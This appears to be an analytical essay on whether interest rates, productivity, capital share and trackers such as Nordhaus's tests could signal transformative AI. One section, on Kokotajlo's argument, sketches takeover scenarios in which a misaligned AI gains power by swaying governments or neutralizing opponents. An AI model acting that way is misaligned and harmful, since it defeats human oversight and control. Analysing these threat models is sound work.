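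Chow and colleagues reply that faster growth still raises rates in standard models with unequal incomes. They accept exceptions if people care only about how their spending compares with other people's, or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as it is now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Fear of extinction would still raise rates under either exception.

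Uncertainty also increases the demand for safe assets, because people save in case things go badly. If consumption growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if its logarithm does), the rule becomes:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + expected growth / elasticity − variance of growth / (2 × elasticity²)

With an elasticity of 1, uncertainty about average growth over the next ten years lowers the ten-year rate by five times the variance of that average. The standard deviation would have to be about 13 points to cancel the 8-point increase in the earlier example. Investors would then see a one in six chance of consumption shrinking by an average of 3 percent a year or more over the decade, which goes beyond ordinary doubts about AI.

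Uncertainty has a larger effect if people dislike risk more than this version of the rule implies, as Wachter and Wachter assume. In their model, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because much of that growth comes from productivity jumps that may never happen, and a safe bond protects investors if they don't. High expected growth can therefore coexist with a low safe rate. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points, but it would be difficult to use as a signal because nobody can observe expected returns on shares directly.

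Another possible explanation for falling yields is that good news about AI makes US government bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make the government better able to repay its debt. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default changed little around the releases.

### Real yields in late 2026

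The real yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds has risen quickly over the past year. It was 1.84 percent at an auction in November 2025 (Enna 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). At the July 2026 auction it was 2.44 percent, the highest since 2008, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). It then jumped from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.91 percent a week later (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*), and was 2.95 percent in early December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

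Higher expected inflation explains little of this. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in September that real yields accounted for most of the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since February.

The current yield is high but below the record of 4.41 percent, set in January 2000, according to Trading Economics' *10 Year TIPS Yield* (2026). The economics writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s. Growth in that boom was nowhere near explosive, so even a yield about 1.5 points above today's could be a false alarm. The record also came about five years after productivity accelerated. In July, before the autumn rise in real rates, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them as only "mild evidence" of transformation.

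The increase since November 2025 is about 1.1 points. Investors could have caused a rise of that size by coming to believe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within ten years. By Chow and colleagues' average estimate, it would correspond to a rise of about 2 points in expected growth. But ordinary causes could produce the same increase.

Government borrowing is an obvious possible cause. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 points when the projected deficit grows by 1 percent of GDP. By that estimate, borrowing alone could explain the past year's rise only if projected deficits had grown by more than 4 percent of GDP. Their own study attributes only about a fifth of the 1-point rise in the natural rate since 2020 to news about government finances and none to news from Federal Reserve meetings, and they call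 the rise a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, and most of the rise they study happened between 2021 and 2023.

The Federal Reserve also influences real yields, and its officials disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Barr has said that AI will increase investment and reduce saving, which would raise the natural rate, and he has modestly raised his estimate of that rate. Warsh argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates. A change in yields could therefore reflect officials' views of AI as well as investors'.

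In early December, nominal two-year Treasury bonds yielded 4.86 percent and ten-year bonds 5.07 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If investors expected growth to take off several years from now, long-term yields should be well above short-term ones. The small gap fits tight monetary policy better, although high near-term inflation could mean that the gap in real yields is larger.

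AI companies' borrowing probably explains little, given Goldman Sachs's low estimate of its effect on other firms' borrowing costs. The November jump in yields followed a slump in AI shares, which is hard to reconcile with growing confidence in AI, though higher rates can push share prices down. Real yields in other countries might help distinguish between the explanations, because worries about US debt should affect US bonds most, while an expected worldwide boom should also raise real yields in countries such as Britain and Canada.

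## Could transformative AI arrive before the aggregates move?

Investment, productivity, the labor share and interest rates could all miss a transformation whose decisive step came before AI was in wide use.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that world output is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. The argument has four premises:

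1. The event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could be a gradual process, and it could come years before any visible disaster.
2. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Little else could speed up the world economy within twenty years or so, so growth will accelerate some time after the necessary AI exists.
3. The point of no return would also be an effect of better AI, but perhaps of different abilities and after a different delay.
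4. Nothing ties the two sets of abilities or the two delays closely together, so the point of no return could easily come first.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. One reason to accept it is that AI may be expensive to run. If an AI cost $1 million a day, as much as about 3,650 workers at $100,000 a year each, few employers would want it, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice. A year of that advice would cost about 0.001 percent of US GDP.

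An AI could also take power faster than it could raise world growth. Raising growth takes years because firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with goals its developers never intended might not need force if it could keep governments from listening to a small group of safety researchers. For example, it could support officials who already believed that a defective safety method worked.

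People could also bring about the point of no return themselves. A company that dismissed the risks could use its AI to win the argument over safeguards, or rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of governments and other actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can noticeably accelerate world growth.

These scenarios show only what is possible, and Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead come with the acceleration in growth or years after it. One objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to be decisive, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that AI able to do so much could probably do something decisive too. Weak-link models support this reply, since they imply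 that automating even 30 percent of tasks might not raise growth much. But they also count against an early takeover, because an AI would have to manage every essential step of seizing power.

### Christiano's doubling criterion

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects more warning from economic data. AI Impacts quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano calls this scenario a slow takeoff, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves that term for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

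Christiano's main reason is that a weaker version of a technology is easier to build and often almost as useful. AI that can raise growth to 50 percent a year should therefore arrive before AI that can double output in a year, probably years earlier. Most past technologies fit this pattern, and nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

The best counterexample may be human evolution, in which a modest change from ape brains led to an enormous difference in power. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that make human groups powerful, whereas developers deliberately make each AI system as useful as they can. Even so, he has estimated about a 30 percent chance of a one-year doubling of world output without an earlier four-year doubling.

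A takeoff that meets the criterion could still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that substitutes perfectly for people and triples its output every year. The table applies these assumptions to an economy where human output grows 3 percent a year and AI output matches it at the end of year 5.

| Year | AI's share of output at year end | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
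| 1 | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 2 | 4 percent | 6 percent |
| 3 | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| 4 | 26 percent | 24 percent |
| 5 | 50 percent | 53 percent |
| 6 | 74 percent | 102 percent |

Output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, then doubles again in year 6. An observer who waited for growth above 10 percent would have about two years before the one-year doubling began. If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the criterion would not be met.

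The criterion could also be met too late to warn of the point of no return. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralize its opponents. Growth rises later, as costs fall, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

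In another scenario, slow adoption keeps growth at 3 percent until growth jumps straight to 300 percent. GDP gives no warning in this case either, but by then profitable AI products, rapid research progress and smaller failures have already alarmed people.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI would become economically useful and decisively powerful at the same time. Christiano considers output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage, and expects firms to deploy new AI much faster than they deployed earlier technologies. Kokotajlo prefers to track the market value of leading AI companies rather than world output. That value can change before sales do, but it also moves for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, as it did in November 2026.

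### Progress inside the laboratories

AI could improve rapidly without much effect on GDP if developers used it mainly to build better AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* predicts that this will happen before AI automates the wider economy. By the time AI could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be able to do more than 20 percent of AI research, which would speed up its own improvement.

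The forecast gives about a 50 percent chance that AI would go from 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. It gives only about a 30 percent chance that AI would go from 20 percent of AI research to all of it that quickly. Someone watching AI research would therefore get a warning earlier, and probably have longer to react, than someone waiting for AI to become useful across the economy.

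National accounts would record little of this research, because they value in-house work mainly at cost. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, and AI makes each dollar ten times as productive. If spending stays the same, GDP doesn't change. Even if statisticians valued the research at the $100 billion it would once have cost, the extra $90 billion would be only about 0.3 percent of US GDP.

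The larger gains would appear when customers used the resulting AI to produce more. Investment data might give an earlier sign if the research required more chips, but would not show better algorithms running on existing ones. Most laboratories have to sell AI services or persuade investors to pay for the next model, which limits how long they can keep their progress to themselves. A government project would face less financial pressure to reveal its progress.

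### The gap in 2026

AI has now proved famous mathematical conjectures, and it writes most of the code at leading laboratories. These abilities once seemed distant, yet US productivity growth is still close to its postwar average. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that different abilities affect the world after different delays.

The gap between AI's abilities and its effect on economic growth doesn't show that any decisive ability is close. A mathematical proof has no market price, and faster coding inside a laboratory helps the rest of the economy only through the laboratory's products. Adoption lags or weak links could also explain the gap. Christiano's view is compatible with it, provided that growth rises substantially before AI becomes much more powerful. Ordinary growth is therefore weak evidence for choosing between his view and the opposing one.

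Evidence from AI labs is more direct but also mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling its help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes his remarks, which he made in a Financial Times interview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in September, saying AI progress had clearly accelerated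 since the summer, partly because of AI's growing role in research, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

Google's two statements can both be true, because AI may be doing a lot of the work while improvements become harder to find, which would keep progress on trend. Jones offers a similar explanation for why major inventions never pushed US growth above 2 percent. The later Gemini models may also have benefited more than Argon did. But companies have reasons to stress AI's role when promoting products and to play it down when reporting on safety, so outside measurements of research speed would be more convincing than either statement.

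### The Industrial Revolution as a test

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth became very fast only around 1850. For many societies outside Europe, the point of no return had arguably passed well before growth accelerated.

A commenter on the forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700. Population is a rough guide to output in this period because most extra output went to feeding more people. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker than it had first seemed, but still thought an observer at the time could have dismissed the early growth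 as recovery and noise.

The Industrial Revolution is a better test of the aggregates. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew about 1.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered this to about 0.5 percent, partly because the older estimates gave too much weight to cotton. They put growth from 1760 to 1800 at only about 0.2 percent a year.

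A rise in annual growth from 0.2 to 0.5 percent would have been almost impossible to notice at the time. If growth had varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as US productivity growth has in modern times, the increase would have taken about 100 years to reach two standard errors.

Income shares changed more clearly. Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, a period he named "Engels' pause," while real wages rose by only 12 percent. If the same price index applied to both, labor's share of income would have fallen by almost a quarter. The profit rate doubled in the first half of the 19th century. Crafts estimates that investment also rose, from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to nearly 12 percent in 1831.

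These would have been better signals than growth, but they developed over decades. After about 1850, wages rose in line with productivity and income shares stabilized. An observer who saw only the later figures could have concluded that industrialization left the division of income unchanged.

The leading economists of the time largely missed the scale of the change. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo expected population growth and scarce land to hold living standards down. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that machinery could hurt workers, but he argued from theory. Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who estimated Britain's national income, wrote with astonishment in 1814 about thirty years of progress in manufacturing. He pointed to steam engines and textile machinery, where the change was easy to see. Britain's raw cotton imports had grown about ninefold between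 1760 and 1787, long before growth in income per person rose much.

Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At 10 times, Britain's 70 years would become four years of 2 percent growth followed by three years of 5 percent. By the earlier calculation for productivity, growth of 5 percent takes about six quarters to detect, which is half of the faster phase. At 100 times, growth would reach 50 percent, but the whole period would last about eight months and appear in only two or three quarterly GDP figures.

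### When the aggregates lead, coincide or lag

The answer depends on whether the transformation requires firms to use AI widely. In the table, the event is the point when AI's effects become hard to reverse.

| Kind of transformation | Investment | Output and productivity | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms gradually automate most work | Leads | Coincide | Coincides or lags |
| AI first automates AI research | Leads if progress needs more chips | Lag | Lags |
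| A government keeps decisive AI to itself | May lead, if the spending is public | Lag | Lags |
| AI takes power or causes a catastrophe early | May give no distinct signal | Lag, or never accelerate | Lags, or never falls |
| Change takes generations, as in Britain | Coincides | Lag in practice, because the change is too small to detect | Coincides, but slowly |

Real interest rates could lead in any of these cases, but only if investors saw the change coming, which would be least likely when a laboratory or government kept its progress secret.

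## What have formal tests for a break found?

A formal test fixes the indicators, and what counts as a break, in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the aggregates that support a conclusion. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived a list of tests from a growth model and applied them to US data. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a tracker that builds on this list. Both broadly found that income is shifting toward capital, and the capital stock toward software and research, but that growth has not accelerated.

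### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as a boundary after which advances in computing and AI make growth rise sharply. He dates its arrival to when growth passes 20 percent a year. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, but growth did not accelerate, because production also needs labor, energy and materials. In his model, growth takes off only if the elasticity of substitution between information capital and these other inputs is above 1.

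The tests changed between versions. The 2015 paper has six tests of production and one of consumer spending. Nordhaus (2017), a revision under the same title, drops the tests of capital-goods prices and wages and adds tests of the elasticity of substitution and of hidden productivity growth. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has the same tests as the 2017 revision, according to the Stanford lab's list. Davidson counts seven tests because his summary follows the 2015 list.

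| Test | Version | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend more on goods with falling prices | Both | Such goods lost a little of their share of spending after 1929 | Negative |
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | 2017 | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948 to 2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Both | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
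| Capital share rises | Both | Up by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster, relative to wages | 2015 | Price decline slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent | Negative |
| Quality-adjusted capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Both | Fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Both | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | Positive |
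| Wage growth rises | 2015 | Slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent | Negative |
| Productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | 2017 | No general acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

The elasticity matters most in the model but is the hardest to test. If capital per worker and the capital share rise together, the elasticity appears to be above 1, but the capital share could also rise because new technology favors capital. Assuming that technology favors neither input, Nordhaus estimates an elasticity of 1.08 for US business outside farming. Allowing for a steady bias toward one input lowers the estimate to 0.66. The evidence collected by Havranek and co-authors also points to a figure below 1.

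The capital-output ratio provides clearer evidence. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as roughly two computers. In the earlier ten-year example with an elasticity of 1.25, the adjusted ratio would rise by about 6 percent a year, but the actual ratio was falling slowly. The ratio for information processing equipment alone rose by 3.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2012, more slowly than in the 1990s, and this equipment made up less than 4 percent of the capital stock.

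Nordhaus tested indirectly for hidden productivity, using industry data from 1987 to 2014. If statisticians greatly underestimated how fast airlines' computers were improving, for example, airlines would seem to produce more from ordinary inputs, and their measured TFP would accelerate. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with TFP growth of nearly 8 percent a year, and even its TFP growth slowed after 2000.

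Gains that go straight to consumers would not show up in this test, so Nordhaus estimates a limit for them separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that if official figures understated productivity growth for these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate aggregate growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, since 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent. Understating growth by that much would matter for the productivity slowdown of the 2000s, but it could not hide explosive growth.

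### How far away was the singularity?

Nordhaus used the two positive tests to estimate how far off a break would be. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent. In the whole US economy, the capital share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. The projection for information capital was more than a century.

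A rough check of the second figure is easy. Information processing equipment and intellectual property (including software and research) together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. If their share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2150.

Nordhaus calls such projections "primitive", and newer data show that they depend heavily on the period used to estimate the trend. On the BLS measure, income other than labor's was about 47 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026. That share would reach 80 percent around 2105 if it rose by 0.42 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus found for the sector after 2000, but around 2063 if it continued at the past year's unusually fast pace of about 0.9 points.

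The introduction to the published article tentatively concludes that a singularity is not near, but says the tests can give "early warning signs" of one. The 2017 revision is more confident about the warning, saying that labor displacement is far off and "will flash warning signals" that leave people time to prepare.

### Could the tests miss a sudden change?

A commenter in a forum discussion of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* objected that past macroeconomic data could not contain any hint of a singularity. If AI starts improving itself rapidly once it crosses some threshold, the economy could look normal until then. Trends from before the threshold would then not help predict what comes after it.

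The simulation cannot answer this objection, because it accelerates slowly by construction. It assumes that machines improve by 10 percent a year and that the elasticity stays at 1.25. Once capital earns almost all income, and leaving depreciation aside, the model gives:

growth rate = rate at which machines improve + saving rate × output per unit of capital

Output per unit of capital then grows by 10 percent a year, so the second term doubles about every seven years. Growth rises smoothly, because no event in the model can make it jump, and it takes at least about 70 years to pass 100 percent a year.

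A change in the elasticity could make the capital share rise much faster. In the earlier example, where effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, the share takes about 109 years to rise from one third to 80 percent if the elasticity is 1.25, but about 22 years if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. A projection made before AI changed the elasticity would therefore put the date decades too late.

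A post on Overcoming Bias made a related point when the paper appeared, calling its model of a singularity far from the only possible one. But the post also praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard and challenged readers to find a simple model that fit the data better. The challenge is fair, because a theory in which the data look normal until the last moment may be true, but it implies that no test of these aggregates could give early warning.

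The results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100, because he did not know how early the tests would detect it. He expected them to give more warning than GDP and less than figures on the economic value of machine learning, with data on information technology in between. He also suggested that the rapid growth of machine learning might be an early sign, though many small industries grow fast for a while without changing aggregate growth.

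### What the Stanford tracker measures

The Stanford lab keeps three tests from Nordhaus's later list: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also leaves out unmeasured productivity growth because it lacks a regularly updated series, but it plans to add one from its own GDP-B project, which tries to value benefits that GDP misses.

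The lab drops the capital-output ratio as an indicator because it could rise at first but should eventually fall. Nordhaus expects it to rise, mostly because he measures capital in different units. In his model, the ratio rises if a better machine counts as more capital, but eventually falls by about 10 percent a year if every machine counts as one regardless of quality.

The tracker's twelve indicators include output growth, labor productivity growth, TFP, three measures of information capital, the ten-year real interest rate, two energy series, and two versions of what the lab calls the network-adjusted private capital share.

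This last measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that becomes capital income anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a server sells for $100. The company that assembles it pays $20 in wages, keeps $10 as capital income and spends $70 on chips. The chipmaker pays $10 in wages, keeps $50 and buys $10 of materials, and the materials supplier pays $4 in wages and keeps $6. Capital receives $66 in total, so the network-adjusted share is 66 percent. The assembler's own capital share is only 33 percent, or $10 of its $30 in value added.

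A figure of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop. The lab tracks the share for electronics, where such a loop might start, and the highest share in any industry. The measure fits the weak-link argument well because a single stage that still needs many workers keeps it below 100 percent. Its main weakness, which ordinary capital shares also have, is that it can rise without any new automation. If the chipmaker raised its price by $30 and kept the money, and the assembler passed on the cost, the share would rise from 66 to 74 percent.

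The lab tests growth in primary energy consumption and electricity generation because rapid growth in the capital stock, especially in computing equipment, would probably use a lot of energy even if the equipment became much more efficient. However, Nordhaus argues that the economy could in theory cut its use of resources per unit of output as fast as output grew. A desktop computer uses roughly ten trillion times less power per calculation than ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Electricity generation can also rise for other reasons, such as hot summers and electric cars. Flat or rising energy use would therefore be only weak evidence about whether a transformation is happening.

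### How the tracker grades an indicator

The grades come from a statistical simulation for each series:

1. The lab arranges the series so that a rise points toward transformation. It converts shares to logits, the logarithm of a share divided by what remains, so that they have no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight line to the data through 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the line tend to last.
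3. It uses this model to generate many artificial histories and refits the line to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the line itself.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 from each refitted model, holding the trend flat at its 2010 value.
5. It compares a one-year average of the actual data with the same average in the simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. Values between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral, and those at or below the 20th count as contradictory evidence.

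By a rough calculation, labor productivity growth over a year must reach about 2.8 percent to count as mild evidence and 4 percent to count as strong. This assumes a 2010 trend value of 1.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in annual growth. If growth jumped to 10 percent, the one-year average would pass 4 percent after two quarters. A return to the 3 percent growth of the late 1990s would usually count as mild evidence. The scale has no grade above strong, so growth of 4 percent and growth of 30 percent would be graded the same.

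### The July 2026 readings

In its update of 1 July 2026, the lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Two indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral.

| Indicator | Reading | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Continues its historical upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues its historical upward trend |
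| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Has recovered since the pandemic and is rising |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
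| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |

The two strong readings correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus found positive. Productivity growth, which he considered the model's most important implication, still shows no break.

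An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, which called the project the Takeoff Tracker, listed the real interest rate as neutral and all other readings as they are now. The lab explained the neutral and mild readings in identical words, so the indicator probably moved only slightly and crossed a threshold. Trammell, a member of the research team, wrote there that the macroeconomic data still gave little evidence of a rapid wave of automation. Real yields have risen about another half a point since July, which would push the indicator higher, though it responds slowly because it uses a one-year average.

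Some of the neutral readings may simply reflect old data. The detailed industry accounts had only reached 2024, so if the network-adjusted shares depend on them, the July readings include nothing from 2025 or 2026, when AI investment grew fastest. The capital-stock indicators have a similar problem because BEA estimates those stocks only once a year.

### How many readings would chance produce?

Even with no transformation under way, each of the twelve indicators has a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong reading and a 5 percent chance of a strong one, if the percentiles are accurate. That gives an average of 2.4 mild or strong readings, including 0.6 strong ones. If the indicators are also independent, the chance of at least one strong reading is 46 percent, so a single strong reading is not cause for alarm.

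The July count of six is well above the 2.4 expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, chance would produce six or more about 2 percent of the time, and two or more strong readings about 12 percent of the time.

But the indicators are not independent. Output growth and labor productivity growth usually move together, two indicators use energy data, and three describe the same shift toward information capital. If the twelve behaved like six pairs, with both members always getting the same grade, the chance of six or more readings at mild or above would be about 10 percent. With four groups of three, it would be 18 percent. A better calculation would simulate all twelve series together, keeping their past correlations, and count how often six or more crossed the threshold.

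Monthly updates increase the risk of false alarms. An observer who checks the tracker for several years and acts on the highest count will eventually see a high count, even if each month's thresholds are accurate.

### The trend held flat from 2010

The most questionable choice is to hold each trend flat from 2010. If an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, with random departures from its trend that have a standard deviation of 1 point, it would normally be 4.8 points above its 2010 value by 2026, far beyond the 95th percentile. It would almost certainly get a strong reading even if its trend had not changed since 1997.

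Such an indicator has a false alarm rate close to 100 percent, not 5 percent. In the earlier Bayesian example, a signal with a 5 percent false alarm rate raised the probability of a transformation from 10 to 57 percent, but a signal that appears whether or not a transformation is under way would leave it at 10. The lab's own notes describe both series with strong readings as continuing their historical trends, which suggests that these readings are at least partly of this kind. Four of the other ten indicators had mild readings. If those ten were independent, chance would produce four or more mild readings about 12 percent of the time.

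The lab made this choice deliberately. It wants to count it as evidence in itself if a trend persists or if gains made between 2010 and 2019 are kept. It also wants an indicator that had been falling to count as evidence of transformation only if it recovers to a higher level, and one that had been rising to count as evidence against only if it falls back. This helps with the real interest rate, which fell for much of the period before 2019. Extrapolating that decline would have made even a modest rate in 2026 look extraordinary.

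Nordhaus's model gives another reason to prefer the flat trend. If effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor stays above 1, the logit of the capital share rises in a straight line. A test that looked only for departures from the old trend would find no break, even as capital went from one third of income to nearly all of it. If the spread of computers since the 1990s was the beginning of the transformation, detrending the data would remove the evidence of it.

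The flat trend is therefore useful for asking whether the economy has been moving toward full automation over several decades. It is less suited to showing whether AI has recently sped this up, which an early warning requires. The lab could report comparisons with both the 2010 level and the continued trend.

The second comparison is easy to approximate for the capital share. The BLS labor share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and about 56.5 percent in 2017. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 52.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026, when the actual figure was 53.0 percent. By that measure, capital's share is slightly below its old trend, so the strong reading would become neutral.

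## What do forecasters expect, and what should trigger action?

The Stanford tracker compares each indicator with its own past. Analysts could instead compare each indicator with what experts predicted for different rates of AI progress. Governments could also decide in advance which readings would lead them to act.

### The 2026 expert survey

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it.

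Respondents gave forecasts based on everything they believed, then new ones for three scenarios describing AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

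An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counts even if few firms use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts, in percent. Growth rates are averages over five years, and labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

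| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| TFP growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Labor share | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Labor force participation | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Unemployment | About 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

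So the median economist expects AI that surpasses people at most tasks to bring growth like that of the 1990s. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent from 1992 to 2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. The AI experts' median for 2050 in the rapid scenario was higher, at 5.3 percent, but no group's median was close to explosive growth.

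In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow adoption of AI, pointing to the decades electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, their overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

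The forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. The survey also ended before most of 2026's progress in AI. But expecting faster AI progress might not have changed the economic forecasts much. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answer questions every month, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

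### Disagreement about effects

When economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 differ, it is mostly because they disagree about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario, and very little because they disagree about which scenario is likely. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in these forecasts into its sources. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

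The last figure is small because most economists expect the scenarios to have similar effects on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of at least 20 percent, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that difference in probability changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

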